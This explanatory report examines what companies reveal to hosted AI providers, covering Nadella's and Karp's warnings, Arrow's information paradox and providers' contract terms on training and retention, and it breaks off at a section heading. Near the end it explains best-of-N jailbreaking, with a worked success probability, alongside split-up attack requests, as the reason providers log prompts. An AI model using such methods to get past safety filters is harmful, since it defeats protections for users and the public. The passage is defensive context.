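# What companies reveal to AI providers, and whether it can be used against them

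## What companies reveal to AI providers, and the claim that they pay twice

Many companies now do part of their daily work with hosted models, which are AI models that run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines and that customers use over a network. The providers are the firms that develop these models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To get a useful answer, a customer has to send some of its own material, such as a contract to summarise, a complaint to answer or a program with a fault in it. Its staff then correct what comes back. In the summer of 2026, several prominent executives warned that companies give away valuable know-how in this exchange, meaning the practical knowledge of how a firm does its work, much of which nobody has written down. They argued that a provider that learned it could improve products that the customer's rivals also buy,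 or could enter the customer's own market.

Providers reply that they do not train their models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit data. This reply addresses only part of the charge. In *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, Friedman distinguishes processing a request, storing it, learning something from the customer's activity and training a model on it, and criticises the warnings for conflating them. A provider can process a request without storing it. It can also learn a good deal about its customers without changing any weights, for instance by counting who uses which feature.

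### The path of one request

Northmoor is a fictional insurer. Its claims handlers use an application bought from a software vendor, which has added a button that requests a first assessment of a claim from a hosted model.

A handler opens a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe and presses the button. The application assembles a prompt, which is everything that goes to the model: the vendor's standing instructions, the policy wording, the plumber's report, the photographs, and perhaps a few of Northmoor's past settlements as examples. It sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to a cloud company, which runs the model on its machines. The model's answer returns by the same route, and the handler sees a proposed payment of £6,400.

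Northmoor's material has now passed through an application vendor and a cloud company, and possibly the provider. The model has not changed, because answering a prompt does not alter its weights. Friedman explains that for this claim to change a general model, someone would have to log the exchange, keep it, select it for training and use it in a later update. Copies can still remain in the vendor's database, the cloud company's logs, or whatever system checks traffic for abuse.

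The handler then cuts the payment to £2,100 and notes that the swelling in the boards is older than the leak. This correction is the kind of judgement that the executives worry about. If the handler types the new figure into the claims application, the correction reaches the vendor and may go no further. It reaches the model only if the handler writes it back into the conversation or the application includes past corrections in later prompts. The vendor has good reason to include them, because they improve the answers. The correction can also reach the provider as feedback, if the application passes ratings on. So the company best placed to collect Northmoor's judgement may well be the vendor, which the public warnings hardly mention.

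Customers of such vendors depend on the vendor's promises about what other companies will do. Reddit, for example, committed in its 2025 advertising terms that the model providers it works with will not train on advertisers' material, according to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*. Advertisers have to trust that Reddit has secured this commitment from the providers and that the providers will keep it.

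The kind of account decides which of these parties are involved and whose terms apply:

- With a consumer account, an employee signs up personally, and the provider's consumer terms may govern whatever the employee pastes in. The employer may not know that the account exists.
- With a business account, the employer buys a workspace from the provider and administers it centrally. ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's version.
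- With a programming interface (API), the customer's own software, or a vendor's, sends requests straight to the provider.
- With access through a cloud, the customer reaches the model via Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex, under an agreement with the cloud company.

In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, Kahn (2026) writes that most large enterprises use the cloud route, but he gives no figure. The cloud company often keeps customers' prompts and answers from the AI provider, although Amazon requires customers of certain Anthropic models to share theirs with Anthropic for safety purposes. Kahn also describes "design partners", firms that test unreleased models and in return often let the provider see much more of how they work than other customers do.

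### Why an agent reveals more than a question

The other invented firm, Draftwell, makes design software. Its engineers write the code with a model, using a business account that Draftwell buys directly from the provider rather than through a vendor or cloud company.

Suppose that Draftwell's exported drawings come out at the wrong scale. If an engineer pasted forty lines of code into a chat window and asked what was wrong, the provider's machines would receive forty lines. Draftwell's engineers instead use an agent, a program that lets the model work through a task in steps, using tools such as file search. The agent searches the code, opens the files that handle export, follows them into the files that handle units of measurement, runs the tests, proposes a change and runs the tests again. The file contents and test results go to the provider's model as the work proceeds. The model retains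 nothing between steps on its own, so the agent program typically resends the accumulated record each time.

The engineer asked one question and never decided, file by file, what to disclose. Yet by the end, the provider may have received the layout of the whole export system, the tests that define what Draftwell counts as correct, a stray comment about an unannounced feature, and the engineer's decision on every proposed change. Such records are usually called usage traces, and they include prompts, tool calls, corrections, ratings, and the answers that people accepted or rejected.

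OpenAI, as a seller of agents, describes the same need. Its *Enterprise signals* says that agents require context, tools and persistence, and gives the example of a sales agent that drafts a new offer using a team's playbook, current customer records and past proposals. A rival sales team would like to see all of that information. Use of this kind has grown fast. In June 2026 Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, produced 64% of the output tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT use still accounted for the overwhelming share in the period it examined, which ended in March 2026.

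Output tokens measure what a model writes, so they are only a rough guide to what a customer has shown it. Still, plugins, the add-ons that can link an agent to company data and tools, are more common at the firms with the heaviest use. In OpenAI's figures, 21% of weekly active users at the top tenth of firms use plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms.

### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

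The best-known version of the warning borrows its structure from a classic economics paper. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that competitive markets produce too little invention, partly because information is hard to sell. It may cost a great deal to discover and almost nothing to copy, so without legal protection, an owner who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor.

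The buyer also has a problem. Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing. Suppose a chemist has found a cheaper way to make a dye. A manufacturer will not want to pay before seeing that the method works, but once the chemist has shown it, the manufacturer can use it without paying. If the chemist keeps it hidden, the manufacturer has to guess how much to bid, perhaps using the average past value of that type of information, as Arrow suggested. Either way, some trades that would benefit both sides don't happen. Arrow added that the paradox would be "no problem" if sellers could retain property rights in the use of what they reveal, but he doubted that the law could ever fully give them such rights.

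Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applied Arrow's paradox to the buyer in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay he posted on X on 12 July 2026. He argued that the buyer has to reveal information to use what it has already bought, whereas Arrow's seller had to reveal information to make the sale. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," he wrote, once in money and again in the proprietary knowledge that makes the model useful. The better the customer wants the model to perform, the more of that knowledge it has to supply.

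Nadella says companies make the second payment gradually, through what he calls "exhaust". According to PPC Land, he says it comes from employees' prompts, the tools that agents call on, "and especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong". In his account, the seller keeps learning about the buyer, while the buyer finds out very little about what the seller has learned. He also objects that providers train on public data and then restrict what customers may do with the models' outputs.

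His remedy is a "trust boundary" around everything in which a company's learning accumulates: its data, usage traces, evaluations (private tests of whether a model's work is good), memory and any model weights adapted to its needs. He says nothing should cross this boundary without consent. His practical advice, grouped under control, capability, choice, cost and compound, is essentially that companies should own their tests and records, tune models inside their own part of the cloud, and keep the software that coordinates the work separate from any one model so that they can replace the model.

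The essay drew millions of views within a day. As PPC Land pointed out, it does not measure how much value passes to providers in this way. It also cites no research that has tried to measure it, and it does not address a factual dispute. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much to AI labs* (Nolan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Nadella says outright that models learn from exhaust, but the providers say this does not happen by default with business customers' data.

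### Karp's warning, and what the critics sell

Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, had made a rougher version of the case eleven days earlier, in a 1 July interview with CNBC, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). He described American companies as "livid" at paying for tokens that bring them no value while the AI labs take their "alpha". In investing, alpha means a return above the market's, but Karp uses the word for whatever gives a business its edge. He said technical customers want control of their computing, models, data and alpha, and want to know "they own the means of production". Nadella quoted that passage with approval.

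Karp's charge goes further than Nadella's. He talked of theft, and of models "caching your data and replicating your business". His evidence was what clients tell him in private. Yet in the same interview he took a much more modest position. He conceded that a company could safely use a closed model, one whose weights the provider keeps to itself, if it got straight answers to two basic and reasonable questions: whether the provider is keeping the data, and whether it intends to enter the customer's business.

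Both men sell what they recommend. Microsoft rents out the cloud in which a company would build Nadella's trust boundary, and sells the software layer for switching between models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he explained that Microsoft built models of its own partly so that enterprises could license them and go on improving them. Microsoft has also put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms that the essay is about. And its assistant, Copilot, reaches into a company's email, files and chat, as The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* observed. Singh, in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, adds that Microsoft logs Copilot prompts and answers too, while committing itself not to train foundation models on them. (Singh runs a firm that advises companies on AI, and so has something to sell here as well.)

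Palantir sells an "application layer", software that sits between a model and a customer's data and controls what the model can reach. It increasingly installs models on customers' own premises. Karp was on CNBC to promote a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that combines Palantir's software with Nvidia's open models, whose weights customers can hold themselves. He said on air that he was profiting from the discontent he described. Palantir also published nine points on "AI sovereignty", which The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* described as a sales pitch. Palantir is a customer and partner of the labs, but according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), it also increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which enterprises and governments deploy AI.

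Kahn found no evidence that the labs steal customers' secrets in the way Karp suggested, and he pointed out a contradiction in Karp's position. Karp thinks that providers should charge for results, as Palantir does, instead of for tokens, but a provider that performed whole tasks for a share of the gain would see more of its customers' know-how than one that sells tokens. Kahn also doubts that most firms have much to fear, because nobody expects Anthropic to go into farming or aircraft manufacturing.

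The providers also have a commercial interest in their denials, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the companies this dispute might scare away. These motives don't show who is right, but they are a reason to ask for evidence at each step of the argument.

### The warning as five premises

Neither Nadella nor Karp sets the case out formally. Put together, it needs roughly these claims:

1. Using a hosted model reveals valuable know-how.
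2. The provider can keep what it receives, or learn from it.
3. What the provider learns helps the customer's rivals or the provider's own products.
4. The customer cannot easily leave.
5. Contracts and law do not deter misuse.

Different fears depend on different parts of the list. Northmoor fears that its claims judgement will turn up in a model that every other insurer can rent. For that to happen, Northmoor's use of the model must reveal the judgement, the provider must absorb it and pass it on, and the law must fail to stop it. Northmoor's ability to leave matters less, because changing provider would not recover what it had already revealed. Draftwell fears that the provider will launch its own design tool. That would require the same steps, but the provider would benefit rather than the customer's rivals.

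The fear about price, by contrast, doesn't depend on most of the list. Even if a provider stored none of Northmoor's claims, it could raise its prices once the whole claims department relied on the model. Friedman thinks this kind of dependence is the greater danger and that warnings about leaking secrets distract from it.

Separating the claims also keeps people from using evidence for one to support another, a common mistake in this debate. For example, a survey showing that employees paste secrets into chatbots is evidence of what companies reveal when they use them, but not that any provider has trained on those secrets.

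### Does use reveal valuable know-how?

OpenAI has published a study showing that companies reveal a great deal through their use of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues, three at OpenAI and two academics working as its paid contractors, took 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise and linked them to employees' job titles. For 973 of those organisations, they used software to sort 8.7 million messages by type of work. They could then report how use varies by department, seniority and industry. In a separate analysis, they matched the usage of several hundred listed companies to financial accounts. They removed identifying details, published only aggregates, and no researcher read individual customers' messages for the study.

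A month before the study came out, Kahn reassured readers that this kind of research covers only consumer services and direct API traffic. It now covers business workspaces too, but he is still right that it excludes customers who use the models through a cloud provider.

OpenAI learned that writing, communication and summarising are the most common uses, and that junior staff send many more messages than senior ones. Those findings would not be enough to run an insurer. The study shows what a provider can see across its customers by machine, but not that this includes any one firm's competitive edge. According to a footnote, the study used only a random sample of the listed companies, to limit disclosure of "commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's enterprise business". OpenAI evidently thinks that patterns of use can be worth protecting when they concern its own business.

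Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, builds on the same study. He argues that even if OpenAI's models don't learn from a customer's usage, the company does. Chavez runs a privacy-software firm, so he too has an interest. His best example concerns what people are working on more than the content of their work. OpenAI has said that rumours of a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, led it to set about 10,000 agents to work on them. The rumours concerned two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's tools among others. After an internal review, OpenAI said that the prompts of one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, could not have influenced its system. If that is so, no know-how leaked through use in this case. But the episode shows that merely knowing what somebody is working on can be worth acting on, and a provider's traffic contains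 many signs of this.

Figures from security companies point the same way but deserve more caution. Singh cites Cyberhaven, which classed 34.8% of the data that workers submitted to AI tools as sensitive, and LayerX, which reported that 77% of employees who use AI had pasted company data into a chatbot. Both companies sell protection against leaks, so they benefit from high numbers. Sensitive data is also not necessarily useful to a competitor. Losing a customer's bank details would be a serious breach, but a competing insurer could not learn from them how to assess a floor.

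The best argument about know-how in the strict sense concerns what each kind of trace contains. According to Singh, prompts contain a firm's internal vocabulary, and corrections contain exceptions and workarounds that wouldn't be in any manual. Evaluations may reveal the most, because they define good work in writing and give examples. Northmoor's single correction about the floorboards is worth almost nothing, but forty thousand corrections, sorted by type of damage, would come close to a guide to how Northmoor values damage and what makes its handlers suspicious.

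Even then the guide would be incomplete. Many handlers will change £6,400 to £2,100 without giving a reason. The record may never show whether the policyholder appealed or whether the handler was right, and it will include handlers' mistakes as well as their expertise. Someone at the provider would have to notice that these corrections belong together and work out what they mean. At Draftwell, the provider would have to infer much less, because the code shows exactly how the product works and the tests show what it is supposed to do. Software companies whose engineers work through agents are therefore the clearest case in which the premise holds, and their products are also the ones a provider could most plausibly build for itself.

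Nadella's description of the knowledge at stake raises a further difficulty. He equates it with what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge of time, place and circumstance, and says that it is knowledge "that no one else can hold". If nobody else could hold it, it could not leak. Some of Northmoor's knowledge is like this, such as which local builders pad their invoices and which streets flood. It is valuable to Northmoor because of where the company does business, and would be useless to an insurer in another country. The know-how most worth taking is more general, such as how to tell old water damage from new in a photograph. But other insurers are more likely to have general know-how already, or to be able to get it by hiring an experienced handler.

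So the premise is partly true. Use can reveal valuable know-how, and it probably does where staff correct a model at scale in a specialised job, hand over their evaluations or let agents work through source code. But much everyday use is drafting and summarising that would tell a competitor little. Finding out how much valuable know-how a particular company reveals would take measurements, and the warnings include none.

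### How well the analogy with Arrow fits

Arrow's paradox is about a sale that may never happen, because the chemist has to reveal the method before the manufacturer pays, and revealing it removes the reason to pay. Northmoor, by contrast, has already bought access to the model, and it discloses information in the course of getting its assessments. This disclosure may be a serious drawback that Northmoor failed to consider when it signed, but it isn't a paradox, because it doesn't stop Northmoor from getting what it bought.

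Northmoor can also control how much it reveals at a time. It could test the model on invented or ten-year-old claims, and use it for letters to policyholders long before using it for fraud work. A seller with one good idea often can't do this, because showing part of the idea gives away the whole.

A hosted model also differs from a human buyer in what it has to remember. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces Arrow's paradox to the fact that a buyer who has inspected information cannot "unknow" it, and gets round the problem with an imaginary pill that makes the buyer forget. No such pill exists for people, but a hosted model can process a prompt and keep nothing of it if the companies running the service set it up that way. The customer's exposure then depends on what those companies store, which is a matter of engineering and contract, and the customer cannot directly observe whether they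 have kept anything.

Two other remarks in Arrow's paper, within a page or so of the paradox, come closer to what Nadella fears and would have given him a better argument. The first is that using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", whatever the law provides. Arrow adds that employees who change jobs also spread it. The second is that valuable information arises "in the daily course of economic life as a by-product" of other activity. His example is an entrepreneur who learns about demand and production conditions simply by being in business. A provider with thousands of corporate customers can learn in the same way on an unusual scale.

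Neither passage establishes that much of the learning goes to the provider. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes instead that experience from use stays with the firm that deploys a model, lowering its costs of adapting the model to its work, and that the underlying model does not improve as a result. This is a modeling assumption rather than a finding, but Nadella's claim of a one-way flow is also an assumption.

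Arrow might not have taken the customer's side, either. He held that once information exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it for just the cost of passing it on, and in that respect he called the difficulty of keeping it private "an advantage". If Northmoor's way of spotting old water damage reached every insurer, honest policyholders might well gain. The harm to society would come later and be harder to see, if insurers stopped investing in better methods because they expected rivals to get them too.

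The analogy helps most with the remedy. Arrow's paradox goes away if the party that reveals information keeps the rights to its use, and a provider's promise not to train on customer data is a contractual version of such a right. Arrow thought such rights could only ever be "a partial barrier", because it is so hard to define an item of information sharply and distinguish it from similar ones. A claims file is easy to define, so a contract can name it and a provider can delete it. The way Northmoor's handlers look at a swollen floorboard, which is the part that Nadella says matters, is much harder to define in a contract.

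## What providers' terms allow them to learn from customers

Providers' terms set different rules for processing, retention, learning from use and training. They protect customers better than critics say in some respects, and worse in others.

### Four things that can happen to a prompt

The machines that run the model have to process Northmoor's claim for the ruined kitchen floor, but they could then discard everything, leaving nobody anything to learn from. If the provider instead stores the prompt and the answer for a few weeks in case of abuse, then deletes them without anyone looking, it has retained the data but learned nothing from it. If its staff notice that many insurers send photographs of damage and decide that a claims product would sell, they have learned from customers' use without changing the model. Training happens only when the provider adds the claim, or the handler's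 correction, to the training data for a later model.

A provider can also skip a stage, for instance by counting requests as they pass without storing them. Training without storage is harder today because providers release a model with fixed weights and train its successor in a separate run, which requires stored data. But in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) expect this to change with "continual learning", methods that update a model directly from passing interactions. If they are right, a promise to store nothing will no longer rule out training.

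### What the business contracts promise

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract with business customers allows OpenAI to use their content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI also promises not to use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. A version dated 1 January 2026 replaced that text, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the contract. Both promises seem to have survived, because in August 2026 Friedman described the same permitted uses, and Dinneen and Vagle quoted the same ban.

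Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". A separate confidentiality clause limits other uses. It treats customer content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms.

The table sets these beside the promises of three cloud companies, as Friedman summarises them.

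| Provider | Promise about business customers' content | Exceptions and qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses it only for the service, the law, its policies and abuse prevention; does not develop or improve its services with it | The customer can explicitly agree to more; OpenAI can use feedback freely |
| Anthropic | Does not train models on it | Feedback; an opt-in programme; storage and safety review for models that Anthropic designates |
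| Google Cloud (Friedman) | Does not train or fine-tune AI models on it without permission | The customer can give permission |
| Microsoft Azure (Friedman) | Does not train or improve base models with prompts | Some features and abuse monitoring may store data separately |
| Amazon Bedrock (Friedman) | Does not train its own or other companies' models on it | May store it for abuse detection with certain models; customers of certain Anthropic models must share it with Anthropic for safety work |

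By default, none of the five providers trains general models on business content. Their terms differ more on safety work and on who else receives the material. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, Anthropic ordinarily has no access to what customers send its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex, except for "Covered Models", a label it can apply to any model it chooses. Customers who use those models agree that Anthropic may retain and review their inputs, outputs "and other data" for safety, even if they had an arrangement for zero data retention. The clause gives Anthropic no permission to train on what it keeps.

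### Feedback, and who can give consent

When a Draftwell engineer or anyone else with a Claude business account presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Sending a bug report can have the same result. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's and customer's identifiers, and it leaves out raw content from connected sources such as Google Drive unless someone has copied it into the conversation.

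Removing Draftwell's name would protect its identity more than its know-how, since an explanation of how to convert units in exported drawings is just as useful without the name. People presumably press thumbs-down when the model gets something wrong, which is when they are most likely to have explained the right answer. Nadella worries most about corrections of this kind. However, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the button for everyone, so a company that knows about this exception can quickly avoid it.

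The exception for feedback is easier to find in the help article than in the contract. Anthropic's contractual ban on training doesn't include one. Another clause lets Anthropic use feedback "at its own risk and without obligation to Customer", but it doesn't mention training or state that feedback includes the conversation around it. OpenAI's contract similarly lets the company "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation" and defines feedback only as feedback about the services.

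Customers can also choose to share their data. Switching on Anthropic's "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic use whatever the customer submits, including to train models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* likewise describes ways for API customers to share data.

Northmoor isn't the customer in either contract. It uses a vendor's application, so the vendor (or the cloud company, depending on the route) deals with the provider, and the vendor could itself consent to sharing. OpenAI's contract also excludes third-party rights, so Northmoor could not enforce OpenAI's promise directly. In addition to the provider's promise not to train by default, Northmoor would need the vendor to promise never to opt in.

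### Staff who use their own accounts

None of these contracts covers what employees paste into their personal accounts. OpenAI may train on conversations in its services for individuals unless the user opts out. Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, work the same way. Even after an opt-out, both companies may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic also uses conversations it has flagged for safety review. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that this can include training models for the team that enforces its usage policy.

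These defaults are common across the industry. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reading 28 documents in all. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, some keep them indefinitely, and some offer no way to opt out. King warned that files uploaded during a conversation may also be used for training. The researchers studied only the policies, so their findings don't show how much of any user's material ends up in a model.

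If a Northmoor handler pastes a claim into a free chatbot, the provider may therefore train on it without breaking any promise to Northmoor. Northmoor's business contract with the same company doesn't change this, because the handler's own agreement applies. OpenAI has a separate setting for whether it may train on the full environment in which Codex, its coding tool, works, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting. A Draftwell engineer who used a personal Codex account and had opted out only in ChatGPT might wrongly think that the opt-out also covered the Codex environment.

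Friedman calls unauthorised use of this sort "a straightforward route by which confidential information can escape", but he gives no figures for how often it happens. It deserves more attention than Nadella or Karp give it, because company material reaches training under the providers' ordinary terms, without a breach or a clever reading of a contract.

### Do the business promises leave gaps?

Dinneen and Vagle think even business customers should worry. They describe "replacement through knowledge acquisition", in which a provider extracts information from customers' use of its models and builds products that compete with those customers. They admit it is unclear whether any lab does this now, and they accept that the existing promises "likely still protect enterprises against both old and new methods of training AI models". They worry about what a provider could do without training a model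 on customer content, or with material that does not count as customer content.

OpenAI defines input as what customers and their users "input to the Services", and output as "output from the Services based on the Input". These definitions are circular, but that does little harm in ordinary cases, where a prompt like Northmoor's is clearly input. Agents are harder to classify. Anthropic's definition of input covers "submissions to the Services by Customer or its Users", but when Draftwell's agent opens a file and sends it to the model, no person has chosen to submit that file. The sensible reading is that the agent submits it for Draftwell, which is responsible for all activity under its account.

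Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which forms part of the contract, uses a wider definition, covering information submitted "by or for" the customer. But its main limits on use apply only to personal data, so they would help Northmoor, whose claims files are full of names and addresses, much more than Draftwell, whose code contains little personal data.

#### Derived and aggregated data

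Suppose Anthropic's software wrote a one-line summary of every prompt from Northmoor and never showed the summaries to anyone there. Northmoor did not submit the summaries, and they aren't responses to requests, so they seem to fall outside the definition of customer content. Dinneen and Vagle infer that Anthropic might be able to keep such material for later use.

Their discussion of the contracts, however, leaves out the confidentiality clause, which lets Anthropic use confidential information only for the purposes of the contract. Anthropic has to use the prompt to write the summary. Summarising prompts to detect abuse would probably qualify as one of those purposes, but doing so to plan a claims product would be much harder to defend.

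The objection is weaker against OpenAI. Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list what a provider may do instead of what it may not do, and OpenAI's contract already does this in the sentence just before the one they quote.

Still, OpenAI seems to interpret that list broadly. Chatterji and colleagues' study of business messages doesn't clearly fit any of the permitted purposes, since economic research is neither abuse prevention nor necessary to provide the service. OpenAI may have had other grounds, such as separate agreements with those customers, but a customer who had read only the list would have had little reason to expect the study.

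Anthropic has published its own method, Clio, for learning from conversations in aggregate. Clio removes identifying details, groups conversations by topic and gives staff the topics instead of the conversations. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system extracts only general patterns and omits private or sensitive details.

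Anthropic can learn from conversations without changing a model. *Clio* (2024) found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. Anthropic has also used the method to improve its safety systems. A company planning a product for carers in Japan would find the elder-care pattern useful, but the pattern wouldn't show how a particular care home arranges its shifts. Similarly, the method might show that many insurers want help with water damage. It would be much less likely to show how Northmoor's handlers tell an old leak from a new one, particularly if no one else does it that way.

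Dinneen and Vagle cite this kind of method as a sign of what a provider could learn from business customers. But the published results exclude Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic said it excluded them because it wanted to study individual use. It did not say that its contracts forbade the analysis. The exclusion applies only to "the results shared in this paper", so it is unclear whether Anthropic runs Clio on business traffic for its own purposes.

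Anthropic made the same exclusion in 2026, when it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR analyse about 250,000 conversations each, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The researchers never received the raw transcripts.

#### Metadata

Dinneen and Vagle have a better case on metadata, which is information about a customer's activity rather than the customer's content. They doubt that "submissions" include patterns of behaviour. OpenAI's developer documentation explicitly separates customer content from "system data", which covers account data, usage statistics, analytics and support requests. OpenAI uses system data to manage and operate its services.

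OpenAI includes the "structured output schema" in that list. This is the template in which a developer specifies the fields an answer must contain. If Northmoor's template had fields for the age of the damage, the pattern of swelling and any earlier claim at the address, it would reveal what Northmoor looks for. The vendor sends this template with the request, as it does the prompt, but the promise about customer content may not cover the template.

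OpenAI's confidentiality clause could well cover a template of this kind. Its definition of confidential information includes customer content and also business information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. Counts and timings that OpenAI records itself are less likely to qualify, because the customer did not disclose them. So the contracts probably leave providers free to learn who uses what, how often and for how long.

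#### Tests, classifiers and other products

Dinneen and Vagle also ask whether a provider could use customer material to write tests for its models, adjust their standing instructions, or train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and abusive. A classifier is itself a model, so training one on customer content would break Anthropic's ban as it is worded. Writing a test is different because a test changes no weights. Anthropic would again have to satisfy the confidentiality clause, but it could argue that it must test a service to provide it. The data processing addendum lists "verifying or maintaining the quality" of the services among the reasons for processing personal data. Customers have good reason to want clearer wording, since a set of hard cases from experienced claims handlers would make an excellent test.

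OpenAI's ban on using customer content to develop or improve "the Services" is wide enough to cover tests and standing instructions for its business products. But the contract defines the services as those for "businesses, enterprises, or developers", so the ban doesn't obviously extend to a consumer product or to a research model that OpenAI uses only internally. Customers would have to rely on the list of permitted uses to rule those out, and that list might allow a classifier that detects abuse.

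The US government has obtained tighter wording. In the version its purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI also promises that, unless the customer explicitly agrees, it will not use customer content "to train any models", except for the customer's own benefit, "or otherwise for commercial advantage". Draftwell would be better off with this wording, though OpenAI may regard it as only spelling out what the standard contract already means. If OpenAI used Draftwell's code to plan a rival design tool, it would clearly be seeking a commercial advantage, but lawyers could dispute whether it was improving "the Services".

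#### Friedman's reply

Friedman was answering Nadella, but his reply is also relevant to Dinneen and Vagle. He argues that the published terms plainly forbid what the more sensational warnings describe. A provider that trained a general model on protected business conversations without permission would be breaking its standard contract, not following its ordinary business model. He accepts that providers can learn from aggregate usage, safety analysis and feedback, and that a contract does not prove that the provider follows it.

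The contract texts support Friedman on routine training, and Dinneen and Vagle mostly agree with him. They disagree about how reassuring this is. Friedman thinks it matters a great deal whether the contract authorises or forbids the feared conduct. Dinneen and Vagle point out that only the labs know what goes into training, and that a provider might break its promise if it expected to gain more than it would have to pay. Their argument is about incentives, and they give no example of a lab breaking such a promise to a business customer.

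### Can a provider change its terms alone?

Anthropic can update its commercial terms at any time. Changes take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them or notifies the customer, or sooner if the law changes, and they do not apply retroactively. But Anthropic can amend its data processing addendum on its own only when changes in data-protection law require it.

Under the May 2025 contract, OpenAI can also update the terms by posting them on its website. It must give at least 30 days' notice of a change that materially affects the customer's rights, but OpenAI alone decides which changes do. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service. They can stop if they object, but that is little help to a firm whose claims department relies on the model.

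Companies with a signed order form are in a stronger position than those that bought through an automated web page. OpenAI's updates to its terms don't affect order forms that both sides have already signed, unless the law requires the change. However, the new terms do apply to services and features launched later, starting when the customer first uses them. This exception gives some support to Dinneen and Vagle's warning that providers can reset terms whenever they release a new model. The US government, by contrast, has to agree in writing to any material change.

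Product-specific terms can also override the main contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* take precedence over its general agreement, as do Anthropic's service-specific terms over its own. The clause on Covered Models can therefore override a promise of zero retention, and a customer that checks only the main agreement could miss it.

Providers have already changed their promises on training, making some stricter and others looser. In its *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services, with no exception for customers who agreed. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms banned training only on content from "paid Services", so the current ban is wider. The largest recent reversal affected consumers and came in September 2025, when, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic began training on their conversations unless they opted out.

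## Stored prompts and the dispute over zero retention

The business contracts stop providers from training on customer content but let them store it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of what passes through its API for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. A customer that wants nothing stored has to apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI decides who gets it.

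Storage matters to the argument about know-how because a provider that held a month of Northmoor's claims could train on them despite promising not to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes the promise "we won't train on your data" from "we don't have your data".

### Why providers keep prompts

Some features require the provider to store data. A user can't reopen a conversation the next day, for example, and an agent can't consult the same file all week, unless the provider keeps the conversation or file. OpenAI calls this stored data "application state" and treats it separately from the logs it keeps to detect abuse. When a customer's software starts a long job and checks back later for the result, OpenAI holds the result for roughly ten minutes. It keeps other material, such as uploaded files, until the customer deletes it.

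Providers also have a legal reason to keep some data. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps the ones its software flags so that a person can check them.

The 2026 dispute was about misuse that cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 variants and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect that all 300 came from the same person.

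Other attacks consist of requests that look harmless separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A computer security student might ask either question, but the two together suggest a break-in.

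Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases in which attackers stole or misused business customers' credentials. A thief with a Draftwell engineer's login would look like that engineer, except that the requests would differ from what the engineer usually sends. To detect the difference, a system needs some record of how the engineer normally uses the service.

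### What a stored prompt exposes a customer to

#### Staff at the provider

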